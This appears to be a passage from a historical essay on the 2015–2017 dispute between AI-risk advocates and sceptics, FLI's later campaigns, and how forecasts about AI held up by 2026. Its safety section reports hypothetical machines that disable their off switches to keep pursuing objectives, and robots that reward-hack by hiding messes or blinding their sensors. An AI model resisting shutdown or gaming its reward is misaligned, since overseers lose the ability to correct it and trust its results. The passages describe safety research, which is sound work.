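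By the Senate hearing of 12 December 2017, the argument was between promoting growth and addressing present harms. Castro told the senators that, for the foreseeable future, machines that fully mimic the human brain would exist only "in scripts in Hollywood". He offered ITIF's innovation principle as the alternative to precaution, and blamed Europe's weaker internet industry partly on its data protection rules. The transcript, the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Digital Decision-Making* (2019), shows that he had support from Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, who saw no need for special AI regulations because existing agencies could adapt the rules they had. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii rejected Castro's view that the goal was simply to race ahead in every sector. He planned a bill creating an independent federal commission on AI, and worried about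 police software that nobody outside the company behind it could inspect. Even so, he told the witnesses that nobody in the Senate was talking about European-style regulation.

The critics got roughly the policy they wanted, but it is doubtful how much they influenced it. ITIF's arguments did circulate in Washington. In *The Decentralization, Distribution, and Democratization of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary for the Niskanen Center, Hagemann (2016) referred readers to ITIF on jobs and urged them to temper "fear-mongering", though he called Musk's own account of the danger very rational. But MIRI had also advised against broad regulation, and FLI had asked for research. Musk had favoured some regulatory oversight since 2014, but he did not make his detailed case for a regulator to the governors until July 2017, near the end of the dispute. The rivalry with China gave Cruz and Castro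 another reason for speed, one that would have appealed to senators whatever they thought of Bostrom.

### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

The best evidence about the press comes from a study of the *New York Times* that Horvitz himself co-wrote, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016). Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million articles from January 1986 to mid-2016 and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three online workers per paragraph to rate how optimistic it was about AI and mark which hopes and fears it contained, such as better healthcare or a loss of human control.

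Coverage of AI rose steeply from late 2009. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. The share of AI articles expressing a fear of losing control also grew, and in recent years it was more than three times its 1980s level. But Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of this fear in thirty years, and they counted a mention even when only one of three workers saw it. When they checked this rule on a different concern, military uses, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express it. The fear of losing control also became more common in Reddit posts about AI between 2010 and 2015, so the increase was probably not peculiar to one newspaper.

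These results undermine part of the critics' complaint. In June 2016 Atkinson wrote of the warnings about AI that the country was "very near the point where these narratives may be accepted as truth". But the *Times*'s coverage of AI had been mostly positive for decades, and still was. He was right, however, that one of the fears he disliked was spreading.

The study can't show whether the pushback worked, because its data end in mid-2016. By then ITIF had given its award, but the AI100 panel, Etzioni and the White House had not yet published. The timing of the rise in coverage suggests that the celebrities were not the only cause of the worry. Fast and Horvitz note that coverage rose sharply after neural networks began to improve and after the *Times* ran a front-page story on the 2009 Asilomar meeting. One of their examples of the fear, also from 2009, describes computer scientists debating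 limits on research that might lead to a loss of control. The debate evidently took place at the same meeting, whose members had hoped to reassure the public.

A reassuring message can spread the fear it is meant to calm, because a journalist has to mention the fear to explain the message. Coverage of a sober report can also spread fear. Griffin (2016) covered the Commons committee's report for the *Independent* under the headline *Government is completely unprepared for the coming robot takeover, MPs warn*, but the article begins with the government's lack of a plan to teach workers new skills.

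Public opinion is harder to trace. Fast and Horvitz cite two polls, one from 2015 and one from 2016, in which people were more optimistic than pessimistic about AI. In the 2015 poll, one in three thought the rise of AI was a threat to humanity. Fast and Horvitz describe existential fear as increasing in these polls, but they acknowledge that the pollsters did not repeat their questions over time. Without repeated questions, the polls can't show an increase. ITIF's vote doesn't help either, because its voters were self-selected. To find out whether the pushback changed minds, someone would have had to ask similar people the same question in 2015 and again in 2017.

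### Money for safety research

The critics probably did little to reduce private funding for safety research. The best-known gift came from Musk, whom they had not persuaded, and several critics wanted more such research. Safety research also continued during the dispute. The Commons committee noted that, in June 2016, DeepMind and Oxford academics were designing a way for people to interrupt a learning system repeatedly without it learning to avoid the interruptions.

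The pushback could have mattered by limiting government funding. The White House had named no sum for safety research, and an official who accepted its advice on superintelligence had no strong reason to propose a large one. Any resulting loss to the field would be hard to trace, because agencies leave few records of money they decide not to budget.

The alarm did not visibly deter investors either. Castro told the Senate that American venture capital for AI start-ups rose from $757 million in 2013 to $2.18 billion in 2014, the year of Hawking's and Musk's best-known warnings, and then to $2.39 billion in 2015.

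### Why the effect is hard to measure

The effect of the pushback cannot be observed directly, but the nearest thing to a comparison is Britain, where Parliament heard directly from the organisations most worried about existential risk and there was no Luddite Award. The Commons committee still decided, much as the White House did, that it was too soon for general rules. This suggests that American legislators might have waited even if ITIF had said nothing. The comparison is weak, because British witnesses made similar arguments (the trade body techUK warned that over-regulation could stifle innovation) and both countries were following the same international debate.

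The concern was also gaining academic standing over the same period. Researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in June 2016, and within months both the Commons committee and Horvitz, in his Senate testimony, cited it. Russell opened his centre at Berkeley that summer. If the critics made the subject less respectable among officials while this research made it more so, the two effects could have cancelled out, leaving no visible sign of either.

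Progress in AI also makes the pushback's effect harder to judge. AlphaGo's victory gave people a new reason to worry and companies a new reason to reassure them, so worry and reassurance would have risen together even if neither influenced the other. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that the pushback gave officials a respectable reason to postpone the question of superintelligence. The pushback didn't stop researchers from working on that question.

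### Scepticism as a political tool

Other people can also make use of a critic's doubts. In 2018 Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, announced two papers on this problem in *October Newsletter*. The first was "Superintelligence skepticism as a political tool".

Baum distinguished between intellectual scepticism, which aims at a better understanding of a subject, and politicised scepticism, which has some other aim, such as avoiding regulation. The standard example dates from the 1950s, when tobacco companies faced evidence that smoking caused cancer. They could make regulation seem premature by persuading the public and politicians that the science was unsettled, without having to prove that cigarettes were safe. Other industries later used the same method against the evidence on acid rain and global warming.

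He thought the method could work even better for superintelligence, for several reasons. The people who know most about AI often build it, as if tobacco agronomists had been in charge of studying cancer. Many computer scientists were already sceptical because they remembered how inflated promises had led to cuts in AI funding, so a company would not need to pay anyone to express doubt. The uncertainty is also unusually hard to remove, because nobody can safely build a dangerous superintelligence to see what it does, whereas climate scientists can demonstrate the warming effect of carbon dioxide in a laboratory. Some of the companies that might want to spread doubt, such as Facebook and Google, also run the services where people get their news.

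Baum saw only hints of this so far, such as academics protecting their field's reputation and the reassurances from Schmidt and Zuckerberg, whose companies had an interest in avoiding regulation. He found no advertising campaigns and few personal attacks, and he noted that Etzioni had apologised for his. He also allowed that the sceptics might be right, and that a company might prefer to express concern to look responsible.

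The obvious objection to the tobacco comparison is that sincere scientific doubt differs from a campaign. The tobacco companies disputed measurements of a disease that was already killing their customers. In 2016 nobody had measured anything comparable for superintelligence, so a researcher could doubt the danger without ignoring any data. Most of the AI100 panel and the 20 fellows who answered "never" to Etzioni were presumably sincere. Baum accepted this distinction but worried that others could use honest doubts for their own ends.

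ITIF comes closest to his description, since technology companies supplied much of its money and it existed to influence policy. It also drew on a sincere sceptic, Brooks, though he helped willingly. But ITIF had invited Russell and Soares to argue their case in public and asked the government to fund safety research, which a group trying to suppress the subject would be unlikely to do. Each side also speculated about the other's motives. Atkinson attributed the warnings about AI to "fear of technology, opportunism, or ignorance".

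In the second paper, Baum recommended concentrating on stopping misinformation about superintelligence before it spreads, because false beliefs are hard to correct once people hold them. That requires knowing which claims are false. Etzioni's headline misstated what experts thought, and a careful reader could have checked it against Etzioni's own data. Atkinson's "more like a century than a decade" was a guess about the future, and nobody could have shown in 2016 that it was wrong.

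## How advocates of AI safety changed their message

Baum wanted people to stop false beliefs about superintelligence before they spread. FLI tried to do this in *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a web page with a list of "myths" about advanced AI.

### From malice to competence

The page describes a typical newspaper article about AI, with a headline about Hawking and the rise of robots and a picture of an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon. FLI wrote that such articles combine mistakes about consciousness, evil and robots, and so sum up the scenario that AI researchers *don't* worry about. A driverless car that hits you does the same damage whether or not it feels anything. A dangerous AI would not need a robot body, since with an internet connection it could make money and pay people to act for it. It would not have to be evil either. FLI wrote that "the real worry isn't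 malevolence, but competence," and gave the example of people who flood an ants' nest by building a hydroelectric dam, though they don't hate the ants.

These points answer Atkinson's talk of machines that "decide they are better off without humans", and IBM's assurance about consciousness. FLI replied to the claim that machines can't have goals by saying that nobody chased by a heat-seeking missile would find it comforting. The example is weak because the missile's makers gave it its only goal, and it does nothing to stop them from switching it off. The control problem is worse if a machine also takes up aims that nobody gave it, and Russell had a simple explanation of how that could happen.

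AI researchers often told Russell that people could "always just switch it off". In a 2019 article for IEEE Spectrum, he answered that a superintelligent machine would have thought of that and taken steps to prevent it. The machine would need only an objective, not a survival instinct, because "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead." He compared relying on the off switch to trying to beat AlphaGo by just putting stones on the right squares.

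Russell and his Berkeley colleagues had already turned this into a mathematical problem in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which analysed a robot that can disable its own off switch. The paper found that a robot certain of its objective has a reason to disable the switch, unless the person at the switch is perfectly rational. A robot unsure what the person wants has a reason to leave the switch alone, because the person's decision whether to press it is useful information.

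In a hypothetical example, a robot estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of helping its owner (worth 10) and a 40% chance of harming her (worth −10). If it disables its off switch and goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it leaves the switch working and the owner stops it exactly when the plan is bad, the expected value rises to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot does better by keeping the switch. A robot that is certain its plan is good expects 10 from going ahead, so it has nothing to gain from the switch and loses whenever the owner presses it by mistake.

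In this example, the robot should keep the switch as long as its owner makes the wrong choice less than 40% of the time, which is the chance that its plan is bad. But once the robot is 99% sure of its plan, it should defer only to an owner who is wrong less than 1% of the time. Engineers who use this remedy therefore have to keep the machine suitably uncertain, even as it learns more about what people want.

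### From superintelligence to accidents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) went further in treating safety as ordinary engineering. It discussed "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to describe five problems.

The robot's designers may give it the wrong objective. If they reward it only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way, which is called a *negative side effect*. The designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they can't list everything else the robot might damage. If they penalised every change to the room, the robot would also try to prevent changes made by people. They could instead penalise the robot for gaining influence over its surroundings, but a standard measure of influence counts the number of distinct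 choices open to the robot. A button that cuts off power to a million homes would count as a single yes-or-no choice.

A wrong objective can also lead to *reward hacking*, in which the robot finds an easy way to score well without doing the job. One example, which came up at the White House workshops, is a robot that covers up a mess or turns off its own vision.

Designers sometimes know what they want a system to do but can't check its behaviour often enough, a problem that Amodei and colleagues called *scalable oversight*. For example, an office-cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones. It could ask everybody in the office about every object, but nobody would buy a robot that did this. In Conn's FLI interview *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (2016), Amodei gave the harder example of a concert ticket, which becomes rubbish only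 after the concert.

The other two problems arise because the robot has to learn. *Safe exploration* means trying new ways to mop without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. *Robustness to distributional shift* means coping with conditions unlike those in training. A robot that learned its job in factories might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office pets with soap. Amodei and colleagues wanted systems to detect unfamiliar conditions and act cautiously. As a first experiment, they suggested building a speech recogniser that accurately estimates its own performance on unfamiliar accents and background noise.

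*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) mentioned superintelligence only briefly, stating that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents". On Google's research blog, Olah (2016) described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative" in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. Amodei still saw a connection between the paper's problems and the extreme scenarios. He told Conn's listeners that if a system more powerful than people had these same problems, "that's how you get to some of the scenarios that Bostrom is describing." He called his disagreement with people like Bostrom tactical. He wanted problems that researchers could test on real systems, so that they could find out which of their fears were right and try again.

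### The promise not to slow AI down

Advocates also assured AI researchers that they were not trying to hold them back. Soares said so at ITIF's panel in June 2015, and that December Russell and Tegmark told ITIF that their goal was "not to slow down AI research". FLI wrote on its web page that there was a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it, and that the best way to win was "not to impede the former, but to accelerate the latter", by supporting safety research. It compared a modest budget for such research to home insurance, which people buy even though they don't expect their house to burn down.

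FLI was also friendly to some of its critics. It sympathised with Brooks and other roboticists over tabloid pictures of metal monsters with shiny red eyes. It told readers that Ng did care about AI safety, and that he prioritised present problems only because he expected superhuman AI later than others did.

Some cooperation lay behind these words. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists the speakers at a technical workshop on AI safety in June 2016, the day before the public workshop that the White House co-sponsored. Amodei and Richard Mallah of FLI spoke on the same day as Horvitz and an official from the White House science office.

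### Joining near-term and long-term concerns

Ariel Conn of FLI watched that summer's White House workshops and noticed that researchers insisted nobody should discuss long-term AI, but then described work on control, transparency and bias, all of which would matter for advanced AI too. Baum (2016) concluded from this overlap, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that people didn't have to choose between near-term and long-term threats, because some actions address both.

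Baum made this argument most fully in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which first appeared online in 2017. He called the two camps "presentists" and "futurists", but thought the more important division was between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who develop it to benefit society. He suggested that everyone in the second group could work together to make it normal for AI researchers to care about the effects of their work, to do technical research that applies to any AI (his example was "Concrete Problems"), and to bring people who understand AI into government.

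Baum advised advocates to emphasise near-term AI because its importance is "relatively easy to sell" to researchers and officials. He expected this to benefit the long term too, because some people who began with present harms would go on to think about future generations, and habits of responsibility might last until what was then long-term AI became near-term.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, also called the division a mistake and listed what each side could learn from the other. They argued that people worried about the distant future should care about present policies and collaborations, because these could shape what happens later. People worried about present harms could use the other side's experience in forecasting and contingency planning. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went further and questioned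 whether the two labels were a good way to divide the research at all.

Not everyone accepted the proposals for reconciliation. Six years later, AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) still criticized talk of superintelligence as destiny for placing it above questions of democratic government, the environment and corporate accountability. Crawford had made a similar criticism in 2016. The proposals showed that the two kinds of work can support each other, but foundations still have to decide how much money to give each.

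### How much the critics had to do with it

The dates don't fit very well with the idea that advocates of AI safety toned down their language because ITIF and others mocked them as alarmists.

The argument about competence is older than the pushback. In his December 2014 article for the World Economic Forum, Muehlhauser wrote that advanced AI probably wouldn't "wake up" or be malicious, and that the danger to humanity was a side effect of its pursuing its goals. He also quoted Russell's explanation that a capable system would protect its own existence "to succeed in its assigned task". That was a year before the Luddite Award and almost five years before Russell's magazine article. The mild tone also predates the pushback. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* called FLI's January 2015 letter "remarkably even-handed" the week it appeared,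 and blamed journalists for the frightening headlines about it.

The critics had more influence on how advocates presented these points. FLI's list answers objections one by one, including the charge that only Luddites worry about AI. Russell's 2019 article mostly replies to sceptics, including Ng, Etzioni, Zuckerberg, Brooks and the AI100 panel. Baum responded directly to the dispute, citing Crawford, Ng, Etzioni and the White House workshops as evidence of the split he wanted to mend.

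"Concrete Problems", the hardest case, came out in June 2016, after the Luddite Award but before the AI100 report, Etzioni's survey and the White House reports, so the last three can't have caused it. Amodei and colleagues did have sceptics in mind, though. They cited two academic critics of Bostrom's book, Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence, when they wrote that extreme scenarios can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Amodei was also pleased that the press had not treated the paper as "the kind of alarmist" story in which Terminator robots kill everyone. MIT Technology Review described it as Google's attempt at a "middle way" between fear of superintelligence and the experts who thought such fear was harming their field.

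But Amodei's stated reasons for writing the paper came mostly from his own work. He had built speech recognisers at Baidu and Google that were almost as good as people on clear, unaccented American speech but terrible with accents or noise. He then became interested in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. Google was using it to control the power in its data centres. A program that only labels photographs can't knock over a vase, because it doesn't act on its surroundings. Amodei and colleagues thought this might explain why researchers had paid so little attention to side effects and reward hacking. They gave the growing use of reinforcement learning, more complex systems and environments, and greater autonomy as reasons to start studying these problems.

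Even MIRI, which had nothing to gain from resembling Google, moved toward machine learning research. Its 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* presents a new research project based on the idea that future general AI may have a lot in common with the machine learning systems of the time. If that was plausible, it made sense to study the control problem through experiments on existing systems.

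Progress in machine learning probably explains why safety researchers turned to engineering when they did, and criticism from sceptics explains some of their wording. Without the sceptics, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) would probably still have used a cleaning robot as its example, but it might have contained fewer remarks about speculation.

### What the new language gained and lost

The engineering language of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) won over people whom Bostrom had not persuaded. According to Amodei, Etzioni said of him and his co-authors, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei thought earlier warnings had put off people like Etzioni because they were too vague to work on, whereas a researcher could write a paper about reward hacking. After he joined OpenAI, a number of people told him they wanted to work on these problems. *Understanding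 and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the work a "landmark paper", and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses its cleaning robot example to explain what can go wrong.

However, a researcher could accept that all five problems were real and still believe that superintelligence was impossible. Readers of the paper had to agree only that machines sometimes do harmful things their designers didn't intend, and Amodei said he had never met anyone who thought nobody should work on that. Such agreement is useful because it produces research, but it is weak evidence of how many people had changed their minds about the danger from superintelligence.

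The new language also made the stakes easy to miss, because "accident" suggests something that people can clean up afterwards. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledged that the risk of larger accidents was harder to judge. But readers would not learn from its examples, such as a robot knocking over a vase or putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, that some people expected the same kind of mistake to end in human extinction. The paper's five problems also did not include Bostrom's "treacherous turn".

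Presenting the safety of a superintelligence as an extension of the safety of a cleaning robot also had a political drawback, because officials could reasonably conclude that ordinary safety work was enough for now. The White House concluded much the same in October 2016. Baum's advice to lead with near-term problems carried a similar risk, because officials persuaded to act on those problems might never hear about the long-term ones.

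Critics on the other side thought the technical approach left out too many present-day problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the five problems with real-world AI failures and finds aspects of those failures that the original categories do not adequately cover. Engineers who ask only where in the design process something went wrong are likely to overlook causes outside that process.

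### The return of blunt warnings

FLI dropped its promise about speed in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. In an open letter, it asked AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. That May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had thought seven years earlier that there was no need to bring up extreme scenarios.

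On 22 October 2025 FLI went further and called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Under the full text, printed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the prohibition would stay until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. FLI later reported almost 65,000 signatures in its newsletter. The signatories included Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and eight Nobel laureates. They also included people with little in common politically, such as Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser.

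Its supporters disagreed about what they had signed. One, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause of 2023. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* quotes him describing it as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Both readings are possible, since a ban that ends once somebody proves the technology safe is also a safety requirement, though it would be permanent if nobody could prove that.

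In 2026 FLI also found a new way to combine present and future concerns about AI. In *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, Hardin (2026) announced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), issued by a coalition of conservative, progressive and civil society groups. Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, FLI and Pause AI. While Baum and Cave had tried to reconcile two groups of researchers, this coalition brought in organisations whose members had their own reasons to worry about AI, such as their jobs or their children.

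The demands became more urgent that autumn. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot". When heads of state called for international control of the most advanced AI, Brakel (2026), speaking for FLI in *We must pressure AI companies*, called this an excellent first step but not enough. He wanted binding oversight and immediate limits on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build better AI, "until the research to make it safe has been done". FLI, which in 2015 had wanted safety research alongside AI development, now wanted a central part of that development to wait for the research.

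Sceptics who had distrusted the promise not to slow AI down could fairly feel vindicated. But FLI had described a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it, and its preference for speeding up the wisdom made most sense while there seemed to be decades left. An advocate who thought that wisdom was losing could call for AI development to slow down and still have the same aim. Not every advocate had made the promise, and Musk had favoured regulatory oversight from the start.

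By November 2026 FLI was attacking Anthropic, whose chief executive, Amodei, shared many of its fears. In FLI's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Tegmark called Anthropic "the most guilty" of the AI companies that he accused of endangering everyone to enrich themselves. FLI quoted Amodei's warning from that September that self-improving AI "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems", and accused Anthropic of ignoring it. The signatories of the accompanying statement against Anthropic included the psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Russell had criticised in 2019 for trusting that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" would take care of AI. Pinker's signature doesn't show that he now fears extinction, because the line that FLI quotes from the statement is about Anthropic's political influence and its bid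 for technological dominance.

FLI has become less careful in how it describes expert opinion. On the myths page, it said that leading experts disagreed about when human-level AI would come, "so we simply don't know". It opened the November 2026 statement with "Experts agree" and went on to say that pursuing self-improving AI would rapidly create systems that people cannot control. Many experts fear this, but surveys of AI researchers show wide disagreement about how likely such a disaster is. Etzioni's headline had overstated expert opinion in the opposite direction.

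## How the critics' forecasts have held up

None of the 80 AAAI fellows in Etzioni's poll expected superintelligence within ten years of March 2016, and they were right. When that period ended, no AI far exceeded the best human minds in nearly every field. Bostrom and Muehlhauser hadn't expected it by then either, so the result doesn't favour either side of the dispute. Some of the critics' other forecasts are a better test because they were bolder.

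### General AI

In December 2015 ITIF said it was beyond debate that fully autonomous machines were "a long, long way off (more like a century than a decade)". Taken literally, that means more than 55 years, since 55 is halfway between 10 and 100. The forecast would therefore be wrong only if such machines arrived before about 2070.

Whether general AI has arrived depends on how strictly one defines it, but the leading models of late 2026 are far closer to it than anything was in 2015. The same model can write software, translate a letter and work on a proof, given only different instructions. Some models also work as agents that operate an ordinary computer by clicking and typing. According to Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *2026 AI Index Report*, agents completed 66.3% of the tasks in a test of this ability in 2025, compared with 72.35% for people.

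The models' abilities are still uneven. Leading models scored below 20% on replicating astrophysics research, according to Virtual Uncle's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index Report*, a blog summary of the same survey. Under a strict definition, one can therefore still deny that general AI exists. But ITIF had said it was indisputably far off, and people now debate whether it is a few years away or already here. The AI researchers in Grace's 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2047, well before 2070.

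The AI100 panel's forecast has held up less well. The panel wrote in AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016) that AI systems are specialised, and that each application "requires years of focused research and a careful, unique construction". This was accurate in 2016, but the panel was writing about the years up to 2030 and did not expect it to stop being true. Today somebody can have a lease summarised by typing a request to an existing model, without commissioning a program for the task.

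Mathematics is the extreme case. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by a single unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three that contained a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explained that the company had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model made headway on fewer than one in ten, but nobody had spent years building a program for any of them. The next month, there was an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859.

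Building a model like that still takes years of research and a lot of money. But a company now does this work once for thousands of uses, whereas the panel expected each use to need separate work.

Grosz and Stone put it more strongly in 2018, writing that "general-purpose AI", a capability that engineers could put into any device to make it more intelligent, "remains science fiction". They were describing the present, but it took only eight years for that capability to go from science fiction to a feature of most phones. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist who chaired AI100's 2026 panel, dated the change even later, saying that since 2021 such tools had gone "from being a point of speculation to an everyday reality" (quoted in Constantin 2026, *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*).

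Grosz and Stone's example of driving and laundry still holds in 2026, since the computers that drive cars cannot fold a shirt. But they wrongly expected that software would also need separate methods for writing, calculating and programming. One method turned out to cover many such tasks.

### Sandwiches and chips

Atkinson wrote in June 2016 that we would be lucky if machines became smart enough to make us a sandwich. As a forecast about robots, this is among the best the critics made. According to AI Index figures cited by Virtual Uncle, robots complete only 12% of real household tasks, though they manage 89.4% in simulation.

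A robot can be fairly good at every part of a job and still fail at the whole. If making a sandwich takes 20 steps, such as opening the bag and picking up one slice of bread, and the robot gets each step right 90% of the time, then it has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of finishing without a mistake. If one mistake ruins the sandwich, that is also its chance of success. (The match with the real figure is a coincidence, since household tasks vary in length.) To make nine good sandwiches out of ten, the robot would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. The same calculation applies to a program that writes code, but the program can run the code, see the error and try again with almost nothing lost, while a robot that drops an egg has to get another one before it can retry.

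Atkinson was right that machines had trouble making a sandwich, but wrong to treat this as a sign of how far they were from being smart. A chatbot in 2026 can plan a sandwich for a guest with three allergies, and the hard part is handling the bread. Software was helping to prove famous theorems before robots could reliably make lunch, so trouble with physical tasks was a poor guide to progress in other areas.

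In the same report Atkinson argued that computer chips were improving more slowly, and he expected AI progress to slow as a result. Even if he was right about individual chips, companies could buy more of them and design them specially for AI. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024. That figure combines better chips with more chips, so it doesn't refute Atkinson's claim about the chips themselves. But his argument also assumed that AI progress depended on chips improving at the old rate, which turned out to be wrong.

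### Driverless cars

The AI100 panel was much more optimistic about cars than about general software. It wrote in 2016 that autonomous transportation would "soon be commonplace", and that within fifteen years traffic jams and parking problems would "become obsolete" in a typical North American city. It expected people to own fewer cars and live further from work, and thought such a city was likely to have self-driving trucks and flying vehicles by 2030.

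Seven years later, driverless taxis had drawn more attention for causing traffic jams than for ending them. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described how they had arrived in San Francisco and a few other cities, where they held up traffic, obstructed emergency crews and occasionally injured bystanders, until the authorities ordered some of them off the streets.

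The surviving services have grown quickly since then, and driverless taxis are now an ordinary way to travel in parts of some cities. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had reached 450,000 trips a week across five American cities by the time of the 2026 AI Index. The Chinese service Apollo Go completed 11 million fully driverless rides in 2025.

These numbers are still small for a city. Waymo's figure comes to about 13,000 trips a day in each of its five cities. If a million people in a city each made two car journeys a day, that would be fewer than one journey in 150. If Waymo's trips then doubled every year until 2030 without any new cities, they would make up about a tenth of the journeys in five such cities. That might well count as commonplace, but it would not make traffic jams obsolete, because a driverless taxi takes up as much road as any other taxi and may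 also drive empty between passengers.

Andrew Ng forecast the progress of self-driving cars better than the panel did. He expected them to arrive slowly because the last fraction of a percent of accuracy is so hard to reach. A chatbot that is right 99% of the time is useful because the user can check important answers, but a car that handled only 99% of junctions correctly would crash within a few days. This difference explains much of why general software overtook self-driving cars, which looked closer to success in 2016.

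The critics' forecasts about physical machines have held up better than their forecasts about software. ITIF, the AI100 panel, and Grosz and Stone all underrated general software. The panel overrated cars, but it was right to be cautious about household robots, predicting that costs and technical limits would keep them to "narrowly defined applications for the foreseeable future". Atkinson, Ng and Brooks all doubted that machines would soon cope with the physical world, and their doubts have held up well. The sceptics' main mistake was to assume that software would progress just as slowly.

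### Jobs

Atkinson predicted in 2016 that AI would raise productivity modestly without changing the total number of jobs. American unemployment was then 4.9%. In November 2026 it was 4.0%, although hiring had stalled and payrolls had fallen by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). These totals do not suggest mass unemployment caused by AI.

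Fortune (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reported that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. This is about 5,000 a month, in a country where roughly 160 million people have jobs. Goldman also estimated that construction employment tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its trend.

The two numbers measure different things, so the difference between them can't be read as a gain of 111,000 jobs. Building a data centre is temporary work, and few of the people who lose office jobs will take it up. The count of layoffs may include some that companies blame on AI when the real reason is poor sales, but it leaves out jobs lost when employers stop recruiting.

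The figures for young programmers suggest that this last effect matters. TechCentral.ie's *Robot Reading*, a summary of the 2026 AI Index, reports that employment among American software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% in a year, while the number of older developers grew. Productivity in software development and customer support rose by between 14% and 26%. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) summarizes these findings by saying that workforce disruption has moved "from prediction to reality" and is reaching young workers first. Other causes, such as earlier overhiring, may have contributed to the fall. Atkinson's forecast was only about total employment, which can remain stable even when graduates can't find a first job.

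The forecast has also held up better than part of its justification. Atkinson relied partly on AI being narrow, which is much less true of the AI in offices in 2026 than it was in 2016. His other argument, that savings from automation create work elsewhere, doesn't depend on AI being narrow, but it hasn't been properly tested yet because the savings are still hard to find. AI100's 2026 panel concluded that AI's economic effect doesn't show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, and that AI "is not yet paying its way", as Constantin quotes it.

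That is less surprising given that employers apparently aren't using AI for everything it can do. Lynch's *AI's Future Is Still a Choice* (2026) reports that Brynjolfsson, one of Atkinson's targets, said in November 2026 that he had never known AI's abilities to be so far ahead of its use. The steady totals of 2026 therefore reflect an economy that has only begun to use the technology. Atkinson's forecast will face a much harder test if employers close the gap quickly.

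The AI100 panel had hedged more. It expected AI to replace tasks more often than whole jobs in the near term, with exceptions such as driving taxis and trucks. As of 2026, it looks roughly right about tasks, but it chose its exceptions badly, since young programmers have had more reason to worry about losing work to AI than truck drivers have.

### AI100 on its own record

AI100 has revisited its earlier work twice. In 2021 it annotated the 2016 overview. The third panel, which published *AI Goes Mainstream* on 10 November 2026, compared developments since 2021 with the second panel's assessments. Its 12 members included Toby Walsh, who had helped to present FLI's letter on autonomous weapons in 2015.

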